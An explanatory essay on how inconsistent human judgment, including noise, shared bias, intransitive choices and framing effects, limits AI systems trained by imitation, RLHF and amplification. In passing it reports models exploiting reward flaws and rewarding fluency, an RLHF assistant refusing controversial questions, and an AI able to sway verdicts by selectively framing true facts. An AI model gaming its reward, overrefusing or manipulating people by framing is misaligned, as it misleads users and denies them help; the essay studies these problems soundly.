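# Inconsistent human judgment as a limit on AI systems trained to imitate it

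## What it means to align an AI by imitating human judgment

Imitation-based alignment is training an AI system to reproduce human judgments or reasoning, either directly or through a learned model of what people approve of. "Alignment" here means getting a system to behave as the people responsible for it intend. Developers use imitation because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer or sound advice, but most people can give an example of one or pick the better of two.

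People contradict themselves. A person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A (an intransitive preference). The same person may choose differently when the options are reworded without changing their meaning (a framing effect), or accept an answer on Monday and reject it on Thursday. It is not obvious how good a system can become by learning from such judgments. That depends largely on whether the errors are random or shared, because averaging removes random errors but keeps shared ones.

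### What each method copies

The simplest method is to train a model to copy what people produce. A developer pays annotators, people who write, rate or compare AI outputs, to write good answers to a set of requests, and then trains a language model to make those answers probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors and some 13,000 prompts. The model learns to reproduce the annotators' mistakes along with their good answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on current training methods, explains that the training loss equals the randomness of the source plus the distance between the source's distribution of answers and the model's. Training can reduce only the distance, which reaches zero when the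 two distributions match. If annotators get a certain kind of question wrong three times in ten, a perfect copy will get it wrong just as often.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) copies approval instead of performance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed it for behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watches two clips, each a second or two long, and says which is better. A reward model, a network that predicts which output annotators prefer, learns to give each clip a score r such that

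P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If three in four annotators choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise the predicted score. The robot learned the backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

OpenAI applied the same steps to language. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs). OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning against it. Ouyang and colleagues say this process fits the system to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to "human values" at large.

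AI feedback replaces many of the annotators with a model that applies written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used roughly ten such principles. The model answered a provocative request, then criticised and rewrote its answer several times, each time using a principle drawn at random. The researchers then trained a model on the final versions. In a further stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices in the usual way. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses a much longer constitution to produce training conversations and to rank possible responses.

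This method copies the part of human judgment that people can put into words, together with a model's reading of those words. The part they can't put into words may be large. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, 2026) used 317 million human preference judgments from seven creative domains to compare how well written criteria and a model trained on the judgments themselves predict preferences. The written criteria did worse in every domain, with the largest gaps in peer review and creative writing, and the gap widened as more people took part in a judgment.

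Amplification is a proposal for training AI on questions too hard for one person to judge. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person answers a question with the help of several copies of the current model. The person poses a subquestion, a copy answers it, and after a fixed number of rounds the person composes a final answer. A second network learns to predict the person's moves so that it can replace the person and produce many more answers. The main model then trains on only the questions and final answers, without the intermediate steps. Training a model to reproduce in one step the output of a slower process is called distillation. The improved model then assists with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term *imitative amplification* for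 the purest form, in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a human who has access to that same model.

Amplification copies the way a person divides a question and weighs the parts. The hope is to end up with something like an "exponentially large team of copies" of that person. The 2018 experiments give only limited support for this, because a hand-written algorithm stood in for the person. One of the five tasks was to say where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find the item's position after sixteen shuffles, the algorithm asked where it would be after eight, then asked where eight more would take it from there. The model learned all five tasks nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers. But the algorithm never contradicted itself, so the experiments don't show what happens with a human, whose errors may build up from one step to the next.

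### Noise and systematic error

Suppose that every answer has a correct score, and that a judge's score misses it by an amount with two parts. One part, b, is the same every time. The other varies at random around zero with standard deviation σ. The judge's mean squared error is then

b² + σ².

The random part is noise: variation in judgments of the same case, with no consistent direction. The constant part is systematic error, which leans the same way across occasions or people. Now take the average of n judges who share the same b and σ, and whose random errors correlate at ρ for any two of them. The mean squared error of the average is

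b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. With b = 3 and σ = 6 the numbers come out as follows.

| Judges | Correlation ρ | Calculation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 9 + 36 | 45 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 + 36/9 | 13 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 9 + 36 × (0.25 + 0.75/9) | 21 |
| unlimited | 0.25 | 9 + 36 × 0.25 | 18 |

Nine independent judges make a much smaller error than one. A modest correlation between judges removes a good part of that gain. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges leaves an error of 18, which is more than nine independent judges would make. Half of the 18 comes from the constant lean. The other half comes from errors that judges share on a particular case, for instance because the same passage misleads them all. These errors may make judgments too high on one case and too low on the next, so they are not part of b, but adding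 judges does not remove them.

A model that learns from many cases may be able to average out errors across cases as well as across judges, but only where the errors the judges share follow no pattern. If judges go wrong whenever the prose is fluent, then fluency predicts their verdicts, and a reward model that fits the verdicts well will learn to reward fluency. The RLHF formula does not prevent this. In their robot and video-game experiments, Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This adjustment accounts for noise but not for people who are reliably wrong in one direction.

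Lambert offers a rule of thumb in the same terms: human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while data from AI judges is "low-noise and high-bias". To see what this would imply, imagine an AI judge with b = 5 and σ = 1. Its error is 26, much better than the single human's 45. Yet repeated AI judgments can never bring the error below 25, whereas nine independent humans reach 13. The temptation to use the AI anyway is strong, since by Lambert's figures a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. One early result fits the pattern loosely. When Bai and colleagues averaged an AI judge's verdict over five separate chains of reasoning, accuracy rose only slightly, as one would expect if most of its errors recurred each time. (Lambert's "low-bias" is of course a comparison with AI judges, and does not make the human b zero.)

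Averaging annotators' judgments does not remove a systematic error, and optimisation can enlarge it. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring outputs, and an output may score highest because of a flaw in the scoring. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier RLHF work rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the model drifts from its starting point. This limits how far the model can exploit the flaw, but the penalty contains no information about the direction of the annotators' bias.

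### Three things "ceiling" can mean

The claim that human inconsistency limits imitation can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The training loss rewards a perfect match and nothing beyond it, which suggests that an imitator cannot outperform its source. In Christiano and colleagues' amplification experiments, the model was always less accurate than the combined system it was learning to imitate, although the method still made progress because the combined system improved too. What this limit means in practice depends on what counts as the source. An RLHF model might write better than any of its annotators can, while remaining limited by what they can recognise. InstructGPT provides suggestive evidence, since annotators preferred its answers to those of a model trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time. Because annotators also supplied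 the training signal, this result shows that the system learned to please them, not that its answers were more often right.

The claim would be less plausible if a model trained only on people's judgments outscored every one of those people on cases whose correct answers the experimenters had withheld. The arithmetic above suggests that this should be possible, because a model that reproduced the average of nine independent judges would have an error of 13, compared with 45 for each judge.

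A weaker limit, and a more plausible one given the arithmetic of averaging, is that the imitator can remove random error from human judgments but not systematic error. Two findings would count against this. One is that extra judgments bring no improvement even where the judges' errors are known to be independent. The other is that a model trained on the judgments of people with a measured bias, with no other source of correction, is less biased than they are. The second finding would be more surprising and would need careful checking, because language models are trained on a great deal of text before they learn from annotators and could have picked up the correction there.

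Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, proves a related limit by treating the human judge as a channel that can pass on only so much information about what people want in a given case. Suppose people might want any one of M clearly different things and the channel carries C bits. If the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the average loss is at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂M. With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits, that is 1 − 5/10, so the system guesses wrong at least half the time, however many other cases have labels. Cao adds that once the useful signal has filled the channel, further optimisation tends to fit quirks of the feedback. How much the bound matters depends on C, and several people who judge the same case independently may together convey more information than one person does, so the bound is not an argument against averaging their judgments.

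**There is no coherent target to learn.** On this view, the formula for b and σ fails because there is no correct score from which to measure people's errors. Lambert contrasts asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who the president of the United States is. He also warns that measured preferences may not be transitive, so people might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so if such a cycle is real, the numbers must contradict at least one of those preferences.

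Researchers who study biased judges often set aside the possibility that no single true ranking lies behind people's inconsistent judgments. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its research agenda on human supervision, *Cognitive Science*, explicitly assumes that outputs have a true quality that one could know in theory. That is reasonable for computer code, which either works or does not, but much less so for poems. The possibility would become less likely if people who saw their own cycles and reversals then settled on the same ranking whatever wording or order they had started from. It would become more likely if the reversals persisted after reflection, or if people resolved them in ways that depended on how the question first came up. The answer may well differ from task to task, and a person can be incoherent about a few close calls but clear about most comparisons.

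### Where human judgment is the only standard

None of these limits applies where something other than a person can check the result. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that people had long failed to prove, and computers verified the proofs line by line. A model can learn such work by making attempts that a program tests, with the test result as its reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable by program wherever possible, partly because a program returns the same score every time and partly because a learned reward is an approximation with flaws that the model can find. A system trained this way can exceed people because its reward doesn't depend on human judgment.

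*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) uses the evaluation procedure to separate tasks that a program can check from tasks that need human judgment. This division does not follow subject lines neatly, and the paper describes tasks in between that can be partly checked. For example, a program can confirm that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, but not that the poem is good.

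*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answers, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. People do many fuzzy tasks reliably, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they cannot state the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is "systematically flawed". Their main example is deciding, from a lot of indirect and overlapping evidence, whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. If reviewers share a blind spot, training on their approval teaches a system to make the mistakes they miss. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that amplification avoids this problem, because it assumes that a single person can judge each subquestion clearly and correctly, and some subquestions will themselves be fuzzy.

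They also point to the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled. Asking more physicists with the same training would not have corrected this shared error. The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and, later, Einstein's special relativity overturned it. Where no such experiment is available, researchers cannot even measure b, because measuring it requires the correct answer. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose to study stand-in tasks that non-experts find hard to judge but experts can mark, or research questions that were answered too recently for the model to have read the answers.

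## Laboratory experiments on intransitive choices and framing

Researchers can test judgments for consistency even where nobody knows the correct answer. For example, if someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no single ranking of the options fits those choices. Most experiments on such cycles use gambles, because the experimenter can state exactly what each option offers and pay people according to their choices.

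A single cycle is weak evidence of intransitive preferences, because random errors can also produce one. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C but picks the wrong option from any pair 20% of the time. On a single pass through the three pairs, this person will produce a cycle 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 in one direction, plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 in the other). Someone who flips a coin for every choice will produce one 25% of the time. Repetition makes accidental cycles much rarer for the first person. If they face the same pair 20 times, the chance that they pick the wrong option in a majority of trials is below 0.1%.

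### Tversky's gambles

The modern dispute began when the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that he could predictably produce cycles. He devised five gambles in which the prize fell as the chance of winning rose. In 2007 dollars, they ran from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40, in steps of 1/24 and $1.40. Each participant chose from each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between so that people would not simply repeat a remembered answer. Participants saw the chance of winning on a wheel and the prize in words.

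The design exploits a shortcut people may use when comparing gambles. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in their chances of winning, which is hard to see on a wheel, so a person may ignore the chances and choose the bigger prize. The gambles at the two ends differ by 4/24, which is easy to see, so the same person may choose the better chance. Someone who does both prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a. Under this kind of rule, which psychologists call a lexicographic semiorder, a person compares the options on one attribute and turns to the next only when the difference is too small to matter.

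Tversky also needed a definition of transitivity that would fit people who do not always choose the same way. He used *weak stochastic transitivity*. Write P(A,B) for the proportion of times a person chooses A when the choice is between A and B. Then

if P(A,B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B,C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A,C) ≥ 1/2.

In other words, a person's majority choices must not form a cycle. Tversky concluded that some participants broke this rule in the direction he had predicted.

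Tversky's experiment can't show how many people make intransitive choices, because he screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Iverson and Falmagne also repeated his analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution for the test and found that only one violation of transitivity was statistically significant. Few people seem to have noticed this correction. A later count found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, and fewer than 25 of the correction.

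### A ranking that changes from day to day

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, who made that count, raise the more basic objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person whose ranking is consistent at every moment, but changes from one day to the next, can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference.

In one example, a student meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). Out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times, and C over A 20 times. She goes to whichever place is nearer, and she teaches in a different building each day, so her choices are reasonable even though the totals look irrational.

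| Day | Places from nearest to farthest | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Each day's ranking is transitive, yet each column has a two-thirds majority, and the three majorities form a cycle. The same arithmetic produces the Condorcet paradox in political theory, where three voters with transitive rankings produce a cyclic majority vote. Averaging can therefore create an inconsistency that was in none of the original judgments. Repeating the questions more times would not remove the adviser's cycle, but recording the day of the week would explain it.

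Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test, the *triangle inequality*:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

It holds because any ranking with x above y and y above z must also have x above z. So x can fall below z only when x is below y or y is below z. If each of those happens 10% of the time, x is below z at most 20% of the time. The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the maximum allowed. Suppose another adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. Her majority choices are transitive, but no mixture of rankings can produce them at these rates, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

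By this test, most of the evidence for cycles disappears. Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice proportions that broke at least one triangle inequality, but Regenwetter and colleagues found only one violation larger than chance would explain. They also tested 107 datasets that pooled many people's choices. Four showed significant violations, about as many as a test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce if there were no real violations.

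They then ran Tversky's experiment again with 18 students and no screening. The students chose among updated versions of his gambles, among a second set with equal average winnings, and among chances to win things like coffee or film rentals. One student significantly violated the inequalities in both cash sets, and nobody did with the other prizes. A simulation with 1,000 artificial alternatives showed that the test would have detected about three in four of them, so too little data alone doesn't explain the null result.

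The experiment also shows why relying on cycle counts is risky. The student with the significant violations produced 29 cyclic triples in the updated Tversky gambles. Another student produced 55 in the set with equal average winnings, yet that student's choices fitted the model of changing rankings well.

However, passing the triangle inequality is weaker evidence for transitivity than it seems. A person who truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but errs one time in three, would choose each preferred option two-thirds of the time and pass. The adviser produces the same proportions, so choice proportions alone cannot distinguish the two. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of cyclic preferences might fit their data as well. Their case for transitivity rests on the simplicity of their model and on how much it rules out.

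### Errors that differ from pair to pair

Failing these tests is also ambiguous, as the psychologist Michael Birnbaum has argued, because people may make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives an example inspired by his work. A person always prefers x to y and y to z, but errs 5% of the time on those two pairs and 25% of the time when choosing between x and z. The sum is then 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, so this person breaks the triangle inequality despite having a single, fixed, transitive ranking.

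Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, also objected that Tversky's statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Birnbaum's alternative is a "true and error" model, which assumes that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a session but makes errors at a rate that depends on the pair of options. Under this model, someone who answers the same question in two ways within a session has made at least one error, so researchers can estimate the error rates by repeating questions.

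The model leaves room for real cycles, and Birnbaum has found some. He applied it to an experiment by Butler and Pogrebna, who based their lotteries on a puzzle about dice. Take three dice with the numbers 2, 4, 9 on the first, 1, 6, 8 on the second and 3, 5, 7 on the third, all equally likely. Each has an average of 5. Yet the first beats the second five times in nine, the second beats the third five times in nine, and the third beats the first five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the option more likely to win the comparison will go round in a circle. Most of Butler and Pogrebna's participants made choices consistent with transitivity, but 7 out of 22 showed evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. (Birnbaum disputes that the dice rule explains them.)

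An error model can also be too flexible. Sopher and Gigliotti explained cyclic choices as transitive preferences plus mistakes, but they had to assume that people erred more than 25% of the time on some choices. Regenwetter and colleagues find such explanations unsatisfying as the error rate approaches 50%, when the theory allows almost any behaviour.

### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to settle whether cycles in people's choices are errors by looking at how long people take to choose. Psychologists have observed for over a century that people make fewer errors and choose faster when they strongly prefer one of the options. Errors should therefore tend to be slow, and a cycle made up of quick, confident choices is hard to explain as error.

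The formal version uses every possible deadline. Of all the occasions when the person faces x and y, let W(x,t) be the share on which the person picks x within t seconds, and W(y,t) the share on which the person picks y within t seconds. The person prefers x if

W(x,t) ≥ W(y,t), whatever the value of t.

Put simply, whatever the deadline, x must have won at least as often as y among the choices made before it.

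Suppose that, when choosing, a person feels a pull s, positive when it favours x and negative when it favours y. The pull varies from one occasion to the next, and a stronger pull in either direction makes for a faster choice. The choices made before a deadline are therefore those where the pull was stronger than some amount m. The condition means that, for every m, s exceeds m at least as often as it falls below −m. Adding up over all m shows that the average of s cannot be negative. If the noise in the pull averages to zero, that average is the person's underlying preference. The argument needs no other assumption about the shape of the noise.

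Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call a cycle a revealed transitivity violation when every preference in it passes this test and at least one is strict. They looked for such violations in two older lottery experiments, one by Davis-Stober and colleagues and the other by Kalenscher and colleagues. Participants in the second experiment chose while lying in a brain scanner. The percentages below are averages across participants.

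| | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Choices per participant | 960 | 200 |
| Possible cycles that violated weak stochastic transitivity | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| Possible cycles where the method revealed every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Revealed transitivity violations, as a share of those fully revealed cycles | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Revealed transitivity violations, as a share of all violations of weak stochastic transitivity | 19.2% | 39.6% |

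The share of fully revealed cycles that violated transitivity ranged across individuals from 2% to 40% in the Davis-Stober data and from 0% to 50% in the Kalenscher data. Multiplying the averages suggests that the method confirmed violations in about 4% of all possible cycles in the Davis-Stober data and 6% to 8% in the Kalenscher data. The true share could be higher, since the method often cannot determine which option a person prefers.

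Two participants in the Kalenscher experiment, whose majority choices each formed a cycle, illustrate how the method sorts cases. Participant 26 chose in the direction of the cycle 55%, 80% and 60% of the time on the three pairs. On the 60% pair, the less popular lottery was ahead at some deadlines, so the method was inconclusive. Participant 27 followed a different cycle 65%, 90% and 60% of the time, and the majority option led at every deadline on all three pairs.

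Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. Their theorem concerns a person's true choice frequencies and response times, but the Kalenscher experiment recorded only 20 choices per pair. A fair coin comes up heads at least 12 times in 20, or 60 percent, about a quarter of the time. Response times add information, but they come from the same 20 choices. The researchers report similar rates of violation in the first and second halves of the sessions, but random error would also produce that result. A more telling check would be whether the same person repeats the same cycle of choices.

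Kalenscher and colleagues classified 18 of the 30 people as intransitive by a numerical index. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, analysed the same 30 people by comparing how well several models predicted each person's choices. Models that allow cycles did best for seven people. A fixed ranking with errors did best for eight, and a changing but transitive ranking did best for six, including participant 27. The evidence was too weak to classify the other nine. If the two papers number participants in the same way, participant 27 is the person Alós-Ferrer and colleagues present as a clear case of a real cycle.

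Still, many of the cycles follow a pattern in which people accept small trade-offs one at a time but reject them combined. In a common cycle in the Davis-Stober data, a person twice gave up $1.27 of prize money for an extra 1/24 chance of winning. Offered both steps at once in reverse, the same person accepted a 2/24 lower chance of winning to regain the $2.54 of prize money, and so returned to the starting point. This cycle appeared in 28 of the 48 cases where the method revealed every preference in it.

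A common cycle in the Kalenscher data went the other way. Participants gave up three percentage points of probability for $25 more, three times in a row, and then gave up $75 to get the nine points back. This is the pattern Tversky had predicted. The difference in direction matters for anyone who pools judgments from many people. Cycles that run in opposite directions can partly cancel when a developer combines them, while cycles that run the same way survive. (What a cycle does to a reward model is a separate mathematical question.)

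The method also counts any influence on choice that does not average to zero as part of a person's preference. If someone consistently misreads small differences on a probability wheel, for example, the method counts the misreading as preference. A revealed violation is therefore good evidence that something systematic affects the person's choices, but it does not show that they would defend the cycle on reflection.

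### The disease problem

Framing experiments keep the options fixed and change only the wording. In the best-known example, which Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between a program that would save 200 people and one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between a program under which 400 people would die and one with a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that 600 would.

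The two pairs of programs have the same consequences, but 72% chose the certain program when the wording was about lives saved and only 22% did when it was about deaths. Neither attitude to risk is a mistake in itself. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) says, "Risk aversion is a taste, not an error." The result is a problem for the usual theories of choice because people's attitude to risk changed with the wording.

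The effect has held up better than many in psychology, though at a smaller size. In the Many Labs project, 36 teams repeated the experiment and found an effect roughly half to two-thirds as large as the original. Gaines failed to reproduce it in the autumn of 2020, when he asked 1,000 Americans about relaxing COVID-19 restrictions and found a gap of only about five percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. But his estimate was unusually small compared with 11 others from the pandemic. Most of those were at least as large as the Many Labs effect, though none was as large as the original.

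He had expected a real emergency to make people think harder and so be less influenced by the wording. His data weakly suggest the opposite. The gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID-19, although that group was too small for a firm conclusion.

### What the descriptions leave out

A serious objection is that the two versions of the disease problem are not quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, so a reader may reasonably take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" may likewise mean at least 400. For someone who reads the sentences this way, the certain program is better in the first version than in the second, and switching is not inconsistent. In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, Kühberger (2023) takes the related view that framing effects point to adaptive ways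 of thinking and not simply to irrationality.

To test whether framing effects depend on incomplete descriptions, researchers can describe every option completely, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Earlier experiments that did so usually found no framing effect, but most had fewer than 100 people in the relevant comparison. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) did find one, but its comparison of complete descriptions involved only 97 people.

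DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the study with 1,697 American adults, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, all with the same type of wording. The table gives the percentage of choices for the risky option, with the descriptions reworded in terms of the disease problem.

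| What people read in the "saved" version | Chose risky | What people read in the "die" version | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 200 saved, or a full account of the gamble | 23.8% | Standard: 400 die, or a full account of the gamble | 47.5% |
| Complete: both outcomes of both programs | 25.0% | Complete: both outcomes of both programs | 34.9% |
| 200 saved, or a 2/3 chance that none are saved | 11.3% | 400 die, or a 1/3 chance that none die | 82.3% |
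| 400 not saved, or a 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 62.0% | 200 do not die, or a 2/3 chance that 600 die | 20.7% |

Complete descriptions shrank the gap from about 24 points to about 10, so the objection explains more than half of the standard effect. It does not explain the remaining gap, which was far larger than chance would produce. The two versions still used different words, "saved" and "not saved" in one and "do not die" and "die" in the other. DeKay suggests that a phrase like "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". A model adjusted for this difference accounted for the remaining effect in his data, although he added the adjustment after registering his other predictions.

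The lower rows of the table may matter more in practice. DeKay could move the share of people who took the gamble from 11% to 82%, or reverse the usual framing effect, by changing which true facts the descriptions mentioned. An AI system that learned which facts to mention first could change people's verdicts without saying anything false.

### Are professionals affected?

Framing also seems to affect professionals. Kahneman recalled that Tversky had put the disease problem to public-health officials, including people who make decisions about vaccines, and that the wording swayed them too. Gaines recounts that they responded with "embarrassed silence" when they learned that their answers as a group were inconsistent. This evidence is thin, since it is an anecdote without published figures. A 1982 study provides stronger evidence. Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors, patients and students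 to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the statistics gave the chance of living than when they gave the chance of dying.

The officials' embarrassment suggests that they saw their inconsistency as a mistake, when they could have defended both answers. It doesn't show which answer they would have kept.

### Choosing and pricing

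People can also contradict themselves when the description stays the same and only the type of question changes. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets, in which one bet offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. For example, a 9-in-10 chance of $10 and a 3-in-10 chance of $30 are both worth $9 on average. Many people who choose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet.

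Such a preference reversal can be written as a cycle. Suppose a person chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but would sell the safer bet for as little as $8 and the long shot for no less than $11. The person then prefers the safer bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as $11, prefers $11 to $8, and values $8 the same as the safer bet. Some economists have taken this as evidence of truly cyclic preferences, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden observed cycles that would explain reversals, and Sopher and Gigliotti replied that errors could account for them. A further replication by Starmer and Sugden again found more cycles in one direction than the other, a pattern that random errors alone should not produce so reliably.

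Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman gave a different explanation in 1990, concluding that the main cause is that people overprice long shots. When asked for a price in dollars, people focus on the dollar prize, start from that number and don't adjust it far enough for the low chance of winning. They focus more on the chances when they choose between two bets.

Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences when asked. A person has no stored price for a bet and has to work one out, and how the question is asked affects what they consider. If this is right, the choice and the price are fairly reliable answers to different questions rather than noisy readings of the same underlying value, so repeating the questions won't make the answers agree.

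Not every theory of preferences formed on the spot has this consequence. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* (Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues, 2018) models a person choosing between 30 for certain and an 80% chance of 40. The person has no settled preference, only past impressions of what such sums are worth. They draw one of these impressions at random, work out which option it favours and by how much, and draw again. They stop when the average across draws favours one option clearly enough. The confidence they require falls as they deliberate, and in a very impatient person it falls so quickly that they decide after two draws.

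The model accounts for much ordinary inconsistency. In it, close choices take longer, and a person sometimes answers the same question differently but would always reach the same answer given unlimited time. An AI trained on many of these hurried choices could in principle recover the considered one. The model always obeys weak stochastic transitivity, so it cannot produce the cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report. Navarro-Martinez and colleagues offer it as a proof of concept and accept that it misses some known patterns of choice. The framing results also cast doubt on whether an AI could recover a single considered answer. If the wording of a question affects which impressions come to mind, longer deliberation will lead to a stable answer for each wording, but those answers may still differ.

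### How much of the inconsistency is noise

Much of the inconsistency in these experiments could be noise. People who face the same pair of gambles 20 times often split their choices, and the response-time method could not confirm about 80% of the apparent cycles in the Davis-Stober data or 60% of those in the Kalenscher data. Some of these cycles may be real, but the data can be explained without them. Averaging removes this kind of noise. Changing circumstances, like the adviser's timetable, need different treatment, because averaging over them hides the reason for the change and can produce a cycle that nobody held.

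Cyclic preferences probably exist, but only in a minority of people. In the most careful classifications, 7 of 30 people in one experiment and 7 of 22 in another were classified as having them, and both experiments used gambles designed to produce cycles. The share may well be lower for everyday comparisons. These people's errors are systematic in that repeating the question does not remove them, though the direction of the cycle may differ from person to person.

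Framing effects and preference reversals are more common than intransitive choices, and they tend to shift different people's choices in the same direction. Each person in DeKay's experiment saw only one kind of wording, so the results don't show which individuals would have switched. But the 24-point gap between the groups means that at least 24 in every 100 choices would have been different under the other wording. With complete descriptions, the figure is at least 10 in 100. The 1981 percentages imply at least 50 in 100.

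A larger panel does not correct this if everyone on it reads the same wording and answers the same type of question. If DeKay had asked a million people about the standard "saved" version, he would have measured the 23.8% more precisely but come no closer to the 47.5%. Giving each wording to half the panel would produce a figure somewhere in between, but we have no particular reason to think it would match what people would choose if they saw both versions and thought it over. The people who rate AI outputs may not show leanings of the same size, since they mostly judge text rather than gambles.

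## Audits of expert judgment and of statistical models that copy experts

People have little practice choosing between gambles or between responses to invented epidemics. Experts judge similar cases every week, so they might be more consistent. An organisation can test this with a noise audit, in which many professionals judge the same cases independently. The spread of their answers measures the noise.

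The best-known audit appears in *Noise* (2021), a book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Two of the three ran it at an insurance company, where underwriters price policies and claims adjusters decide what to pay on claims. According to *How noisy is your company*, an article in strategy+business, the median difference was 55% between underwriters who priced identical policies and 43% between adjusters who valued identical claims. Each difference is a percentage of the two figures' average, so quotes of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by 55%. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives how much variation they would expect, the median answer was 10%.

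Noise in these quotes costs the company money even if the average price is right, because a quote that is too high loses the customer and one that is too low loses money on the policy.

### Sixteen cases and 208 judges

For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 US federal judges in late 1979 and showed each the same 16 imaginary cases on cards. Each card described a bank robbery or a fraud in seven facts, most of them at one of two extremes. For example, the offender had either no record or twelve arrests and four convictions, and the sum involved was either under $1,000 or over $100,000. The judges could impose any combination of prison, supervision and fine.

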